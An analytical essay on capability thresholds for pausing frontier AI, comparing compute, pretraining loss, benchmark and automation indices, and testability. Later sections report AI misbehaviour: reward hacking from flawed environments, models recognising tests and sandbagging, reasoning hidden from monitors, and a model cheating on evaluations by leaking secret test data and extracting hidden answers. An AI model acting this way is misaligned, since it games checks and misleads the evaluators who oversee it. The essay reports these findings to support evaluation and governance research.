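| OpenAI: Critical, in tracked domains | Could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm | Also reduce the risks during development | Implied for development if safeguards are inadequate |

Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model with Astra's hacking skills could reach OpenAI's Critical level without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds.

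The companies also differ on when they would halt. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. At CB-2, for example, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

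Anthropic promises to delay work only for models past the automated research threshold, and only in two situations. In one, it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Reaching CB-1 or CB-2 therefore doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause, although both are capability thresholds in the sense Koessler and colleagues use.

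OpenAI's commitment looks firmer because it requires safeguards before deployment at the High capability level and also during development at the Critical level. But a 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

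Exceptions like this raise the question of what to compare a model with. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers count only the risk they add to what competitors are already causing, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. CB-2 partly avoids this by comparing what a team could do with the model to what it could do with the best AI of 2023, so the threshold doesn't rise as rival models improve. However, Anthropic can still cite competitors when deciding whether to proceed.

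### Anthropic's test for a doubling of AI progress

The automated research threshold is based on how fast AI is improving as well as what a model can do. Under Anthropic's definition, the rate of progress has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, which together have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase in one year, not 18-fold.

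Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the best sustained rate it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, caused much of the doubling. Making researchers twice as productive doesn't meet the test by itself, because doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 after readers pointed out that its earlier wording was ambiguous.

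A revision in July settled another doubtful case by specifying that the threshold isn't met if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate stays constant or falls. Anthropic reasons that other obstacles may keep offsetting the acceleration. But if a chip shortage were offsetting the effect of automated research, progress could speed up suddenly when new chips arrived, and the threshold would have given no warning.

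The threshold can also give warning because Anthropic counts a doubling that it expects as well as one it observes. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met the threshold because of expected future models, although it didn't consider its newest released model to have met it. Acting on a forecast leaves more time to prepare. But outsiders can't check a forecast by testing a model. They would need to see the company's research records and its reasons for expecting the acceleration. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

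### Cases that thresholds can miss

A model that helps experts but not novices wouldn't cross CB-1, which concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. It would cross CB-2 only if it could stand in for a world-leading specialist on a well-resourced team, such as one with recent PhDs and millions of dollars. Neither threshold covers help given to a skilled biologist working alone on a small budget.

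This gap could matter even though there are few such people. If the model raised an expert's chance of success from 20 to 40 percent, it would add 20 percentage points per attempt, about twice what the novice gained in the earlier example. Experts would then add the same risk as novices with about half as many attempts. A developer could close the gap by setting a permitted increase for each type of attacker, but this would require more tests. It might also restrict a model that is valuable to legitimate biologists, who use the same help.

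A model that can only describe a software flaw may be fairly harmless until someone connects it to a program that lets it run code, see the errors and try again. A threshold should therefore apply to the model together with any tools an attacker could plausibly obtain. Karnofsky takes this approach when he pictures future models as remote workers who can write code and use the internet.

Under that rule, though, a new tool can push an old model over the threshold without any further training, so one test before release isn't enough. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a large increase in the effective computing power used for training, or after six months' worth of post-training improvements had accumulated. A developer that retests can restrict a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has already published.

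A model may also have to enable every step of an attack before it crosses a threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 refers to "end-to-end agent design and deployment", which includes designing, validating, formulating and spreading the weapon. Suppose a model can do everything except the last step, which the attackers already know how to do. They are as dangerous as they would be with a model that could do it all, but on a narrow reading the model is still below the threshold. The wording also permits a broader reading, since it covers what a team could accomplish "using the model", which allows for skills the team already has.

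Requiring a model to help with every step makes sense if the step it can't help with is a real barrier. If attackers have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing that step, they will almost certainly fail even with perfect help on all the others. But in the earlier example, help with a single step raised the novice's chance of success from 0.2 to 10 percent, so the number of steps a model can do is a poor guide to the danger. A threshold based on the attacker's overall chance of success would be more accurate, but evaluators would have to estimate that chance even though they can't safely test some of the steps.

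## General measures of capability: compute, pretraining loss and benchmark indices

To set a threshold for a specific danger, evaluators need to know who might attack and which step is stopping them. A limit on general capability doesn't require this knowledge, so every developer could accept the same number before anyone knows which dangerous ability will appear first. But a general measure has no direct connection to harm, so somebody still has to decide which value is too high.

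The candidate measures of general capability are the amount of computation used in training, the prediction error of a newly pretrained model, a combined score on many benchmarks, and the share of AI research that AI does. Companies normally want their models to look good on tests, but a limit on any of these measures would make a company near it want its model to look worse.

### Training compute

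Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on making a model. A common approximation for pretraining is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, each weight takes about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 450 billion active parameters and 27 trillion training tokens would need about 7.3 × 10^25 operations.

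Compute can be estimated earlier than any other measure, because a developer has to choose the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) and reserve the chips before training starts. Outsiders can estimate it without seeing the model if they know how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision often used for training. At 40 percent of that speed, 25,000 of them would take nearly four months to perform 10^26 operations.

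Lawmakers have therefore used compute to decide which models their rules cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 (Chinese news report by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Developers whose models cross these thresholds take on safety and reporting duties but don't have to pause.

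Developers can stay under a fixed compute threshold and still make much better models, because the same amount of computation produces more capability every year. If the efficiency of training methods triples annually, then after two years 10^26 operations achieve what 9 × 10^26 achieved before.

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that this was already happening. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic's page as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

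Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models. He guesses that the company's Opus 4 models had about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter, which gives the total of 7.3 × 10^25 in the example above. The disclosure therefore shows that a 10^26 threshold misses some important models, but not necessarily the strongest ones.

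According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. This forecast comes from a company with an interest in the rules, though Anthropic has also been asking since June for a lower threshold of 10^25. If efficiency triples every year, the lower threshold would offset about two years of progress, but it would also cover more models that pose little danger.

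Reinforcement learning weakens compute thresholds even when the law counts the computation it uses, as SB 53 does, because an operation spent practicing coding tasks may add more or less capability than one spent predicting text. Computation after training is a bigger gap, because the training total is the same whether a user lets the model work on a problem for a minute or a day. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that laws aimed at the scale of pretraining were at risk because companies were turning to "reasoning" at the time of use.

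Developers could game a compute limit by using a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. The small model's training run might then fall below the limit, although much of its ability came from computation used elsewhere. The recitals of the EU Act include computation for synthetic data in the total, but an auditor would need good records to trace it. Developers could also exploit differences in numerical precision. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, so a rule has to specify whether both kinds of operation count equally.

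Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A limit on a company's total research compute would therefore be harder to avoid than a limit on a single training run. But it would control the speed of research and would be a poor measure of any particular model's capability. Efficient training also makes it easier to build a dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster, which is mainly a problem for international agreements.

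### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A developer takes text that it kept out of the training data, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and calculates:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, which is why people also call the loss log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

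In a November 2026 essay for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed them as a basis for shared limits. He thinks pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, while prompting and reinforcement learning bring them out. On this view, a lower loss leads to new abilities even if nobody has a test for them yet. The table gives his main figures. Its middle column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens, calculated as e^(−L), where L is the loss, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

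| Log-perplexity | Mean probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which he can't name in advance |

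OpenAI was already close to the last row. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Another improvement of the same size would lower the loss to about 0.703.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. His proposal is a conditional pause triggered by general measures of capability, but PYMNTS, a business news site, points out that he set no first limit and no date.

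One advantage of pretraining loss is that it falls gradually during a training run, so a developer can stop when it reaches the limit, before reinforcement learning turns the model into an agent. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also reflects improvements in pretraining whether they came from people or from AI. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and loss would reflect them even if no one could say how much of the research AI had done.

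Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. The easiest to fix is that companies use different test data and split text into tokens differently. OpenAI measures loss on its own codebase, using a fixed snapshot according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Competitors can't normally get this test set, but Microsoft got permission. thezvi quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as reporting a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. This result can be compared directly with those of OpenAI's models because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

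Suleyman suggests measuring loss in bits per byte when models use different tokenizers. Suppose a text of 1,000 bytes becomes 250 tokens for one model, with a loss of 0.80 per token, and 200 longer tokens for another, with a loss of 0.95. The second model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token, because its total loss is 190, compared with 200 for the first. Dividing by the number of bytes and converting to base-2 logarithms gives 0.27 bits per byte for the second model and 0.29 for the first. An outside body would still have to supply secret test data that none of the companies had trained on.

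A harder problem is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point more sharply, according to thezvi. If no one can predict which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.70, a limit set there can't be derived from a particular danger. It would have to be a precaution, based on the view that the next large step is too risky with present monitoring methods.

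Loss also has a floor, because some text is unpredictable even in principle, but the level of that floor is unknown. If it were 0.60 for OpenAI's test data, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the avoidable error. If it were 0.20, the same fall would remove 11 percent. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller improvements in loss will mean larger leaps in intelligence, so limits set at equal intervals of loss might allow bigger and bigger jumps in capability.

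Loss also leaves out what happens after pretraining. thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Kaplan built much of his reply on this problem.

### Kaplan's case against a limit on loss alone

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures on December 4 and compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The table uses the figures that 机器之心 reports from his post. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so an Anthropic model with a loss of 0.25 doesn't necessarily predict text better than an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.76.

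| Model | Loss on its developer's scale | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
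| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

If OpenAI had promised not to go below a pretraining loss of 0.88, the limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but allowed o3, at 0.902, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Reinforcement learning had improved o3 in ways that its pretraining loss doesn't reflect. Similarly, GPT-4o and o1 have equal losses, but their scores differ by 15.5 points.

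This is a strong argument against using loss to rank models that had different amounts of reinforcement learning, but a weaker argument that loss has stopped being informative. Among the seven Claude models from Fable 5 onward, the model with the lower loss has the higher score in 20 of the 21 pairs. Both measures improve over time, so the pattern doesn't prove that lower loss caused the higher scores. But Kaplan's most striking examples come from the years when companies were first training models to reason, which may have been an unusually large change.

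The relationship between pretraining loss and general capability isn't stable enough to convert one into the other. METR found in November that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while general capability scores hadn't accelerated as much, 机器之心 reports. According to thezvi, the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is partly a measurement artifact. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

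Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure, an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Near the end of pretraining, developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model at each step, which lowers the loss. A developer could postpone this until after the official measurement. It could also add other training objectives or switch to a kind of model that doesn't predict one token after another. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer could make it look worse and give up almost no revenue.

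*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a developer builds a very capable model that never writes the letter "Z". The model would give every "Z" in the test text a probability of zero. Since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, the model's loss would be infinite too, which would put it infinitely far from the limit.

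Auditors would notice that trick at once, but subtler versions exist. Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A company might have good engineering reasons for changing its tokenizer or predicting several tokens at once, and either change could make its losses impossible to compare with earlier ones.

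Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring flaw in one of them can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing what its developers intended. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence from Anthropic that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

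As further evidence, Kaplan cites automated audits of misbehavior in four Claude models that went through similar later training. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, lists scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Larger pretrained models scored better. But four models are a small sample, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test. Some of its good score could come from behaving well for the auditors.

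Pachocki is worried because he expects models with lower loss to become more aware of evaluations and harder to audit. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do a wider range of tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this but thinks monitoring models can improve along with the models they monitor. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about whether hidden reasoning or badly designed rewards will cause more trouble, and neither has a controlled comparison. Researchers could run one by training a strong base model lightly and a weak one heavily until both reached the same capability, then comparing how often each misbehaved.

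Larsen and colleagues share some of Kaplan's doubts but reach a different conclusion. They think reinforcement learning could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They also worry about an overhang of unused training methods, which is like the hardware overhang except that someone who never agreed to the limit could obtain the methods through theft or a leak.

Even so, they would accept a limit on loss if a reasonable third party judged compliance. A delay is useful unless faster progress afterward does more harm than the extra time does good. Once the first standard existed, developers could add limits on later training and on research into pretraining methods. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that the measure is incomplete, but it doesn't help if the limit itself leads companies to train in a more dangerous way.

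Kaplan would use loss as an early warning rather than as the sole limit, and add three kinds of measurement: general capability after training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these with external evaluators working inside the companies and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model in its own research. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so their positions are closer than the debate suggests. IT之家 lists no limits for Kaplan's measures, so these, the hardest numbers to set, would still have to be chosen.

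### Benchmark indices

The capability index that Kaplan uses began at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. A single benchmark, or standard set of tasks, is useful only for a while, because old models fail almost everything on a hard one and new models pass almost everything on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes how to combine many benchmarks into one scale that covers both old and new models.

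Their method resembles the statistics behind some school exams. Each model has an unknown capability C, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. No model has to take every test, because if models X and Y share one benchmark, and Y and Z share another, the results for Y connect X and Z. The numbers on the scale are a convention, like IQ points, and a 10-point gain near the top may not represent the same increase in practical ability as one near the bottom.

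Saturation makes it hard to tell strong models apart. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Models with capabilities of 140 and 160 would score 27 and 73 percent, so the test separates them easily. Models at 180 and 190 would score 95 and 98 percent. With 200 questions, chance or a few errors in the answer key could account for that difference. The index can place the stronger models accurately only if it includes harder tests.

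According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's version of the index, most of the benchmarks in it are already below the level of the company's top model, and the result depends on which benchmarks are included. METR had the same problem with its time horizon measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a wide interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks.

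Epoch AI's index has narrower intervals, but they still matter for a limit. It gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a 90 percent interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval is about as wide as six months of progress. A limit of 155 would fall inside the interval and require a rule about uncertainty. If work must stop when the top of the interval reaches the limit, it stops early and the developer has a reason to measure carefully, whereas using the bottom lets a developer continue because its measurements are poor.

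The index is also weighted toward tasks with answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI cautions that the speedup it has measured may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check. Mathematics and programming suit both benchmarks and reinforcement learning, so a model may improve quickly on the index without improving as much at persuading people or running a laboratory.

Benchmarks have an advantage over pretraining loss because outsiders can run them on a public model themselves. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, and a final score usually isn't available until the training that follows pretraining is complete. By then the dangerous model may already exist. A developer could test partly trained versions along the way, but each round takes time and money.

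Kaplan argues that an index is harder to game than loss because a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. This argument is weaker for internal models than for models on sale, because a company can test an internal model with poor prompts and few tools, report a low score, and then give its own researchers a much better setup. Even Kaplan's chart mixes settings. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. A common limit would need a fixed procedure and equally thorough elicitation for every model.

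It would also need common benchmarks. Anthropic's version draws on roughly 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to a companion page of the same notes, *Epoch AI*. Its scores therefore aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones. Developers can train on public tests, which inflates scores. Keeping the tests secret prevents this but makes the index harder for outsiders to check.

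### AI's share of AI research

A model's general ability may matter less than how its developer uses it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. A limit on that speedup would target recursive self-improvement directly.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an automation index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The share of work that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes Nathan Calvin, who included the 26 percent figure in a list of criticisms of the company. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the index, so every rating could share the same mistake, such as giving Claude too much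 credit or misjudging how much a human supervisor contributed.

The result also depends on how tasks are counted. Suppose a company records 100 research tasks and Claude leads 26 of them. If managers combine those 26 into 10 larger tasks, the total falls to 84 and Claude's share drops to 12 percent, even though the research is the same. A company near a limit could also assign each project a person who approves whatever Claude suggests. Auditors would need to read a sample of the work and judge who made the important decisions.

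Even an accurate share doesn't directly measure acceleration. If AI does a fraction f of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). The speedup is 1.35 for a share of 26 percent, 2 for 50 percent and 10 for 90 percent. So the index could rise steadily for a long time before research suddenly became much faster. The formula assumes that f is a share of working time and that AI only replaces work people would have done anyway. But Claude may also run experiments nobody would have had time for, or have to wait for scarce chips.

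METR has proposed an outside measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement, counting the cost of labor, experiments and running the AI. The AI achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial of the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement in speed.

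Six AI models then worked on the same problem with budgets of up to $10,000 each. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. These numbers are small, but the starting point had already been optimized for years, the estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and companies have since built stronger models.

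The contest is public, so other testers could repeat the trial without relying on a company's account of its own staff. That makes the result easier to trust than evidence from inside the company. But the contest covers one narrow research problem, while internal evidence covers more of the research. A developer could also withhold its best internal model or the tools its researchers use.

### Using several measures together

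A combined limit needs a rule for what happens when the measures disagree. With a loss limit of 0.88 and an AECI limit of 145, for example, GPT-4.5 crosses only the loss limit and o3 crosses only the AECI limit. Both models would therefore trigger a pause if crossing one limit were enough, but neither would if a model had to cross both.

The stricter rule would have halted GPT-4.5 even though it was the weaker model, and adding more measures would produce more such halts. The looser rule lets a developer avoid a pause by gaming whichever measure is easiest to change. A compromise is to begin closer testing when the early measures, compute and loss, cross their thresholds, and to pause only when the later ones do. That would avoid many unnecessary halts, but no one could decide whether training should have been stopped until it had finished.

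| Measure | Calculation | Earliest reading | Who can check it | How a developer could game it | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total arithmetic operations | Before training, from the plan | Auditors or cloud providers with chip records | Use another model's output as training data; exploit unclear counting rules | More efficient methods and computation at the time of use |
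| Pretraining loss | Average error in predicting held-out text | During pretraining | Auditors with access to the model, training code and a secret common test set | Delay the final training steps; change the objective or tokenizer | Gains from reinforcement learning and tools |
| Benchmark index | Statistical fit to scores on many tests | Usually after later training | Anyone for public models; evaluators with access for internal ones | Test with weak prompts or tools; choose favorable benchmarks | Abilities above the hardest tests or outside all of them |
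| Automation index | Share of research work that AI leads | Once staff use the model | Auditors with access to research records | Redefine tasks; add nominal human supervision | The effect of automation on the speed of progress |
| Expenditure horizon | Budget at which AI and people are equally cost-effective | Once an agent can attempt the research task | Outside testers with access to the model | Withhold the best model or tools | Research unlike the test task |

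## Whether tests can show that a threshold has been reached

A limit on hacking skill or on a benchmark index can start a pause only if somebody can tell when a model has reached it. A trigger is testable if a third party could run the test, whoever writes the rule chooses the score that counts as reaching the threshold before anyone sees a result, and at least one possible result would show that the model has not reached it.

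OpenAI's 2023 phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" fails the second condition because it sets no score. A quiz that every new frontier model passes fails the third. Pistillo wants standards bodies to replace each company's own levels with a common list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills behind a dangerous ability. Evaluators can test a component skill more easily than a whole attack, but a model might become dangerous through a combination of skills that isn't on the list.

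### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

One genuine success proves that a model can do something, but failures are weaker evidence that it can't. If a model fails a task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It takes about 300 straight failures to bring that figure down to 1 percent. At a 1 percent success rate, an attacker who could try 100 times and recognize a success would still have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one.

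METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for company policies, describes a practical way to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Evaluators choose a task that any model with the ability should be able to do. They then try to get the model to do it, working as hard as a malicious person with a copy of the weights would, for example by training it on harmful tasks, giving it tools and running several copies together. If the model still fails, it very likely lacks the ability, but if it succeeds, the evaluators need a harder task.

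Many published tests stop before the model fails. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), distinguishes between exploring what a model can do and giving it harder and harder tasks until it fails. Only the second approach puts an upper limit on the model's ability. He warned in February 2025 that hard enough tasks were becoming difficult to make. METR had spent months on research problems that take people eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people do in the first two hours.

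This is one reason developers increasingly say they "cannot rule out" a capability level. Another is that some policies require developers to act when in doubt. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it explained that its policy required stronger protections for a model unless the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on the key tests, so Anthropic applied the protections without deciding whether the model needed them.

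OpenAI used the same words, "cannot rule out", about Astra's hacking ability in August 2026. A few weeks later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical level. The phrase can therefore describe a model that is already past the threshold as well as one that may be well below it.

A developer can also decide that a model is below a threshold without being sure. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". When it rewrote its policy that month, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which models seemed to be approaching thresholds but nobody could say definitively whether they had crossed them. The company had hoped that thresholds would help the industry act together, which is difficult if people can't agree on when one has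 been crossed.

### Why test scores mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20 percent of its attempts. If the user can check the answers and keep the best of ten, the chance of getting a solution rises to 89 percent. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including picking the best of several attempts and letting the model reason in steps before answering, but it thought the scores were unlikely to be far too low. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. The longer interval makes each test better but gives a model more time to improve before the next one.

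People who use a model may not get its best performance either. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A test of people working with a model also measures their skill at using it, and a determined attacker might become more skilled than a volunteer.

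Tests can also be too easy, as Luca Righetti, a METR researcher who helped run a large biology trial, explains in a METR post (2026). While models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, companies could use the low scores to help rule out danger. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so those questions could no longer help rule it out.

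Even a hard test may be a poor proxy for the harm that a threshold concerns. Most benchmarks consist of tidy, isolated tasks that a program can score. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that METR rated its own longer tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale. They averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A model might therefore have a long time horizon on METR's tasks and still be a poor researcher. A test can also understate the risk if it leaves out tools or human skills that a real attacker would have.

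Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested, perhaps because the files are suspiciously neat or the instructions sound artificial. It may then behave better than it would elsewhere, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model can do a task 60 percent of the time, but recognizes the test in half of its runs and fails those on purpose. It will score 30 percent, so the test won't show that its ability is above a threshold of 50 percent.

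To correct the score, evaluators would need to know how often the model recognizes a test and what it does then. They can look for signs in its written reasoning, but this misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but didn't report how often they occurred. Evaluators can also compare a model's results on the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, or train it on similar tasks to make it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose.

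### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR couldn't reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated so much, even though METR had good access to it, including its raw reasoning and a "railfree" version. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

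By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would score its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its 50 percent time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

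| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Counting the attempts in which the model cheated as failures may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

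METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art and that the model didn't reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, but a trigger is supposed to catch a model that departs from the trend, so the trend can't be the main evidence that a model hasn't departed from it.

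An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was easier for METR to assess. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged that the model posed little risk from automated research. The range was wide, but a rough measurement is good enough when even the top of the range is far below the dangerous level.

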